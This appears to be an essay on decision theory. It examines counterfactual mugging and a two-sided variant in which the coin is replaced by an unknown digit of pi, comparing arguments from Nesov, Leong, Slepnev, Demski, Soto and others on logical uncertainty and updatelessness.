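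## When the coin is an unknown digit of pi

In every version of the game so far, the coin could have landed the other way. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in the mugging with a digit of pi, which could not have been different. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on learning that the digit was even.

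If you have never calculated that digit, you might give even and odd a 50% chance each. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that already follows from what you know. If the digit is even, it could never have been odd, so the self who would have won the $10,000 is in a logically impossible situation.

### The two-sided game with a digit

Leong argued in 2020 that the two-sided game can also be played with a digit of pi, after first assuming that it couldn't. Omega tells you whether the digit is even or odd and asks for $100 either way. It gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would pay when given an input that says the opposite. As with the coin, you get $9,900 if you always pay and nothing if you never do.

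The argument uses Leong's solution to Parfit's hitchhiker, from the earlier post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. A predictor can ask how you would respond to an input that describes a situation, even if that situation is impossible. In Leong's model, an agent turns its observations into a label for a situation and then chooses an act for that label. It can choose an act for the label "the digit is odd" even if no consistent situation fits that label.

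A reader of Nesov's post had made the same point in 2009. The reader saw no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were odd. But anyone with your source code could run it on the input "the digit is odd" and see what you would do if you were *told* that.

Leong also points out that in a deterministic universe, a coin that landed heads couldn't have landed tails either. Leong grants that the two cases still differ. Two consistent worlds fit what you know about the coin, but only one fits what you know about pi, and you miss the contradiction in the other because you haven't done the calculation. But Omega only has to produce an input, which it can do in both cases.

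This is a good defence of the two-sided game but a weaker one of the mugging. Even if Omega's prediction makes sense, the $10,000 in the mugging would go to someone in an impossible world, and you would need a reason to care about that person.

Leong hoped that people who pay in the two-sided pi game would also pay in the pi mugging. A commenter, apparently Demski, expected some people to pay only in the two-sided game, because always paying there is sure to leave them better off in the case they are really in. They wouldn't need to consider any other case, so they wouldn't learn to do so from the game. This objection also applies to the coin, but it is stronger for pi because the other case is impossible.

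### Checking what Omega tells you

In Leong's version, you can't calculate the digit. If you could, you could get more than $9,900 by paying only when Omega tells you something false. Suppose the digit is even. Omega tells you so, and you keep your $100. Omega also predicts how you would respond if told "the digit is odd". You would calculate the digit, see that the statement is false and pay, so Omega gives you $10,000. This is the same strategy as paying only when the coin picks up an impossible spin.

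Nesov's Omega would defeat the trick, because it also takes the part of your code that works out whether the digit is odd and replaces it with the opposite answer. Your check would then agree with what you heard.

| Your policy in the two-sided game | Omega changes only what you hear | Omega also changes your calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only if your calculation contradicts Omega | $10,000 | $0 |
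| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Omega may have trouble changing a calculation cleanly. One reader asked Nesov what you would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that your knowledge of a distant digit has little to do with the rest of what you know, so Omega can find it and change it. Your knowledge of small numbers affects far more of your reasoning, so it is harder to change.

The forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, argues that even a distant digit of pi can be too entangled with other mathematical facts to change. An advanced reasoner might calculate the digit by many methods at once, some of them encrypted. Omega would then have to falsify more and more of mathematics to keep the false digit consistent with everything else.

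If Omega changes only the calculations it can find, its prediction depends on both your policy and how you think. Suppose two reasoners both pay only when they notice a false digit. Omega overlooks the first one's hidden calculations, so it predicts that this reasoner will notice and pay. It finds and changes the second one's calculations, so it predicts that this reasoner won't notice and will refuse. Only the first gets the money, which is why the post calls the problem unfair.

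This unfairness can arise in either game, but in the two-sided game you can avoid it by always paying. That policy involves no calculation for Omega to tamper with, and it earns $9,900 whatever the digit is. In the mugging, always paying also makes Omega's methods irrelevant, but it costs you $100 if the digit is even.

### Alice's hidden card

Garrabrant's card game raises the same issue as the mugging without requiring us to imagine mathematics being different. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version in which Alice holds a card that is either high or low, and Bob states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars either way. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If he thinks the chance of a high card is q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p equals q, so he does best by saying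 what he believes.

Alice would save 25 cents by showing a low card. By hiding it, she protects the self who might have held a high card, because Bob then can't assume that a hidden card is high.

The commenter on Leong's 2020 post recommended this game because nobody has to ask how Omega handles an impossible case. Bob thinks about Alice's strategy, as a poker player would. To add logical uncertainty, a program can deal the card using a calculation whose result neither player can predict. If the program deals a low card, a high card was mathematically impossible, but Bob still has to consider it because he doesn't know which card is impossible.

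Leong correctly replied that in a single game, Alice has no real reason to hide a low card unless Bob is a powerful predictor. *Embedded Agency* stipulates that Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. Leong did agree that Bob is always predicting something coherent.

The commenter wasn't sure whether a card game could do the same for the two-sided game. The obvious attempt fails because once Alice has shown her card, Bob knows what it is and doesn't need to ask what she would have done with the other one. Her other self can no longer affect her, so the two selves are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other player's defection hurts you even if you defect too. A working card game would have to make Alice's losses depend on her whole strategy even after she showed her card.

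### A program that searches for proofs

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev wrote the mugging with a mathematical coin as a short program. The player can search only through short proofs. Omega can search through medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the player completely. It takes a long proof to show whether the digit is even. The payoffs are:

- The player loses $100 if the digit is even and the player pays.
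- The player gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and Omega finds a medium proof of the statement "if the digit is even, the player pays".
- In all other cases, the player gets nothing.

The player looks for short proofs of what each act would earn if the digit is even and if it is odd. It adds the two amounts for each act and picks the act with the highest total.

A short proof shows that paying earns −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only by earning nothing in the first case and $10,000 in the second, which would require Omega to have a medium proof that the player pays if the digit is even. But if the player refuses, Omega can also prove the refusal by simulating the player. Together, the two proofs would form a medium proof that the digit isn't even. This is impossible because proving that requires a long proof, so the player pays.

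Slepnev saw a serious flaw in this result. The digit is hard to calculate, but the player doesn't know that. For all it can prove, there might be a medium proof that the digit is odd. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so "if the digit is even, the player pays" would then be true of every player, and Omega would reward refusers too.

To rule this out, the player would have to prove that no medium-length proof settles the digit. It can't do that with short proofs, just as it can't use them to calculate the digit. Slepnev's player does pay, but only because it can't work out how much it would get by refusing.

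Demski suggested that the player could make an educated guess about whether a calculation is hard, based on experience or the assumptions behind cryptography. An agent could use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. Slepnev allowed that this might work. The agent could think for a short, fixed time, choose the program with the highest expected payoff, and let that program play.

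A simpler remedy is to change how Omega makes its prediction. Slepnev's Omega looks for a proof of an "if" statement whose first half may be false, whereas Leong's Omega gives the player the sentence "the digit is even" and works out the response. With Leong's Omega, a player who refuses to pay gets nothing from Omega, however easy the digit is to calculate, and the player can prove this from the rules. This change works for both the mugging and the two-sided game.

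### How much mathematics to ignore

Even with a well-defined Omega, someone who wants to pay in the mugging has to decide which mathematical facts to set aside. Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi. The AI has to write a program that will be able to calculate the digit by the time it faces Omega. The AI thinks that even and odd are equally likely, so it should write a program that pays. But when Omega asks for payment, the fact that the digit is even may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

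To avoid wanting to rewrite itself, such an AI seems to need a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, which it keeps using even after it learns which statements are true. Slepnev found this startling. In the two-sided game, the AI doesn't need these probabilities, because a program that always pays earns $9,900 whatever the digit is.

Demski's example shows how much can depend on the choice of probabilities. Suppose Omega bases the mugging on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Many quick tests can raise or lower the probability you assign to the number being prime, and Demski asks how many of them you should use when deciding whether to pay.

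Suppose the number has 100 digits. Omega tells you that it isn't prime and asks for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 if the number had been prime and Omega had predicted that you would pay. The table shows what willingness to pay is worth, depending on what you take into account.

| What you take into account | Chance that the number is prime | Average value of being willing to pay |
|---|---|---|
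| It has 100 digits | 0.44% | −$56 |
| It also ends in 7 | 1.09% | $10 |
| Its digits also don't add up to a multiple of 3 | 1.63% | $65 |
| The result of a complete test | 0% | −$100 |

So you should refuse if you consider only the number's length, pay if you also look at its last digit, and refuse if you test it fully. Demski saw no clear line between ignoring too much and too little.

In the two-sided game, always paying beats never paying by $9,900 in every row. The choice of row matters only if you also consider a mixed policy. If you are very confident that the number isn't prime, you could plan to pay only if Omega says that it is. Compared with always paying, this gains an average of $56 in the first row and $100 in the last, and does worse in the other two. If the number turns out to be prime, you lose $100 instead of gaining $9,900. Always paying gives up at most $100, and it saves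 you from relying on probabilities you don't trust.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial rule for the mugging, which is to use any fact that Omega leaves unchanged in its hypothetical. In the post's example, a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Omega asks you for $1 if the bit is 0, and gives you $2 if it is 1 and you would have paid. Before choosing a policy, you can look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time.

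If you always pay, you make an average of ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If you pay only when the second bit is 1, you make ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. So you should look, as long as the second bit is the same in Omega's hypothetical as in reality. If Omega changes it too, you should choose your policy without looking.

By this rule, you should use the prime number's last digit if Omega doesn't change it. If Omega changes only what it tells you, you may use anything you can calculate, including whether the number is prime. The rule is less helpful if you don't know what Omega changes.

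You could also ask how Omega chose its question. Nesov suggested thinking of the digit's position as random. If Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit, which is 5, then the odd case is no longer impossible. One of Demski's readers applied this idea to an Omega that says it would have paid you if the second prime number were 4. Demski first replied that you shouldn't adopt Omega's beliefs, because some muggings are bad deals, but later allowed that you might pay even when the counterfactual is absurd, if you knew that Omega's procedure was equally likely to select true and false statements. Paying would then be part of a policy that does well across many muggings.

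### Learning the digit later

Martín Soto, who has worked on this problem with Demski, argued in 2024 that there is a basic trade-off between learning and being updateless. Knowing a digit of pi may be useful in many situations, but if you let it guide your actions, you give up the gains from acting on your earlier probabilities. You can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what you had learned.

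Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can respond to information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the past self still has to decide which facts the agent's later actions should depend on, and may decide badly because it knows so little.

Another reader proposed updating on calculations but not on observations, and accepted that this would lose some money in mathematical muggings. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. The pi game supports this doubt, because in it you learn a mathematical fact by hearing Omega state it.

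Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the drawback of never updating with a case in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If paying was right the first time, then by the same calculation you should pay forever. By the hundredth week, you may feel foolish, and more so if Omega is using a digit of pi.

A strange prior can also make an updateless agent refuse to pay. Suppose you initially thought there was a 50% chance that you lived in a world of lizards who give large rewards to people for updating. You might then refuse to pay in ordinary muggings on Earth for the sake of the lizards' reward, however much evidence you had that you lived on Earth.

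Demski considers a compromise in which the agent updates on each thing it learns, but only after a delay, so it would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop. Demski doesn't endorse this as a firm requirement, and it can be costly in the two-sided game. Suppose Omega plays that game every week with the same digit. An agent that treats its two answers as separate would earn $9,900 a week until it updated on the digit, and nothing afterwards. It would also stop paying after the delay if Omega told it the opposite parity, so it would lose this income whether the digit was even or odd.

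An opponent could also object that an agent that expects to update will want to rewrite itself so that it won't. In 2024, Demski replied that no theorem showed that UDT agents wouldn't want to rewrite themselves too. In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published theorems that partly fill this gap under strong assumptions. But these theorems measure the agent's performance by its own prior, so the agent can't use them to decide how much mathematics that prior should contain.

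The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) keeps the updateless rule but lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. In the post's example, Alice is playing chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. She has never considered that the other driver might refuse to swerve whatever she does. When this occurs to her, she works out what probability she should have given it at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best under that revised prior. One drawback is that a driver who would otherwise have swerved can exploit her by driving straight, which makes her think of the possibility and swerve.

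The post leaves mathematical uncertainty for later work. In the comments, one defender considers an agent that first thinks of a mathematical statement when it learns the proof. The agent is supposed to use the probability it should have given the statement beforehand, but nobody knows how to assign such probabilities. The defender sees this as a problem for every theory that needs them. It affects any updateless argument for paying in the pi mugging, but not the comparison between always paying and never paying in the two-sided game.

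Demski also discusses a suggestion from Garrabrant and Diffractor that an agent could choose its policy by a kind of bargain between the possibilities it considers. The agent would look for a policy acceptable from the standpoint of each possibility, instead of averaging over a fixed prior. Demski notes that this is hard to apply to the mugging, because you gain nothing in the case where you pay, so paying isn't acceptable from that standpoint unless the mugging is part of a larger deal. In the two-sided game, a bargain is easy to find. Always paying is worth $9,900 more than never paying whether the digit is even or odd, so it is the better policy however likely each case was.
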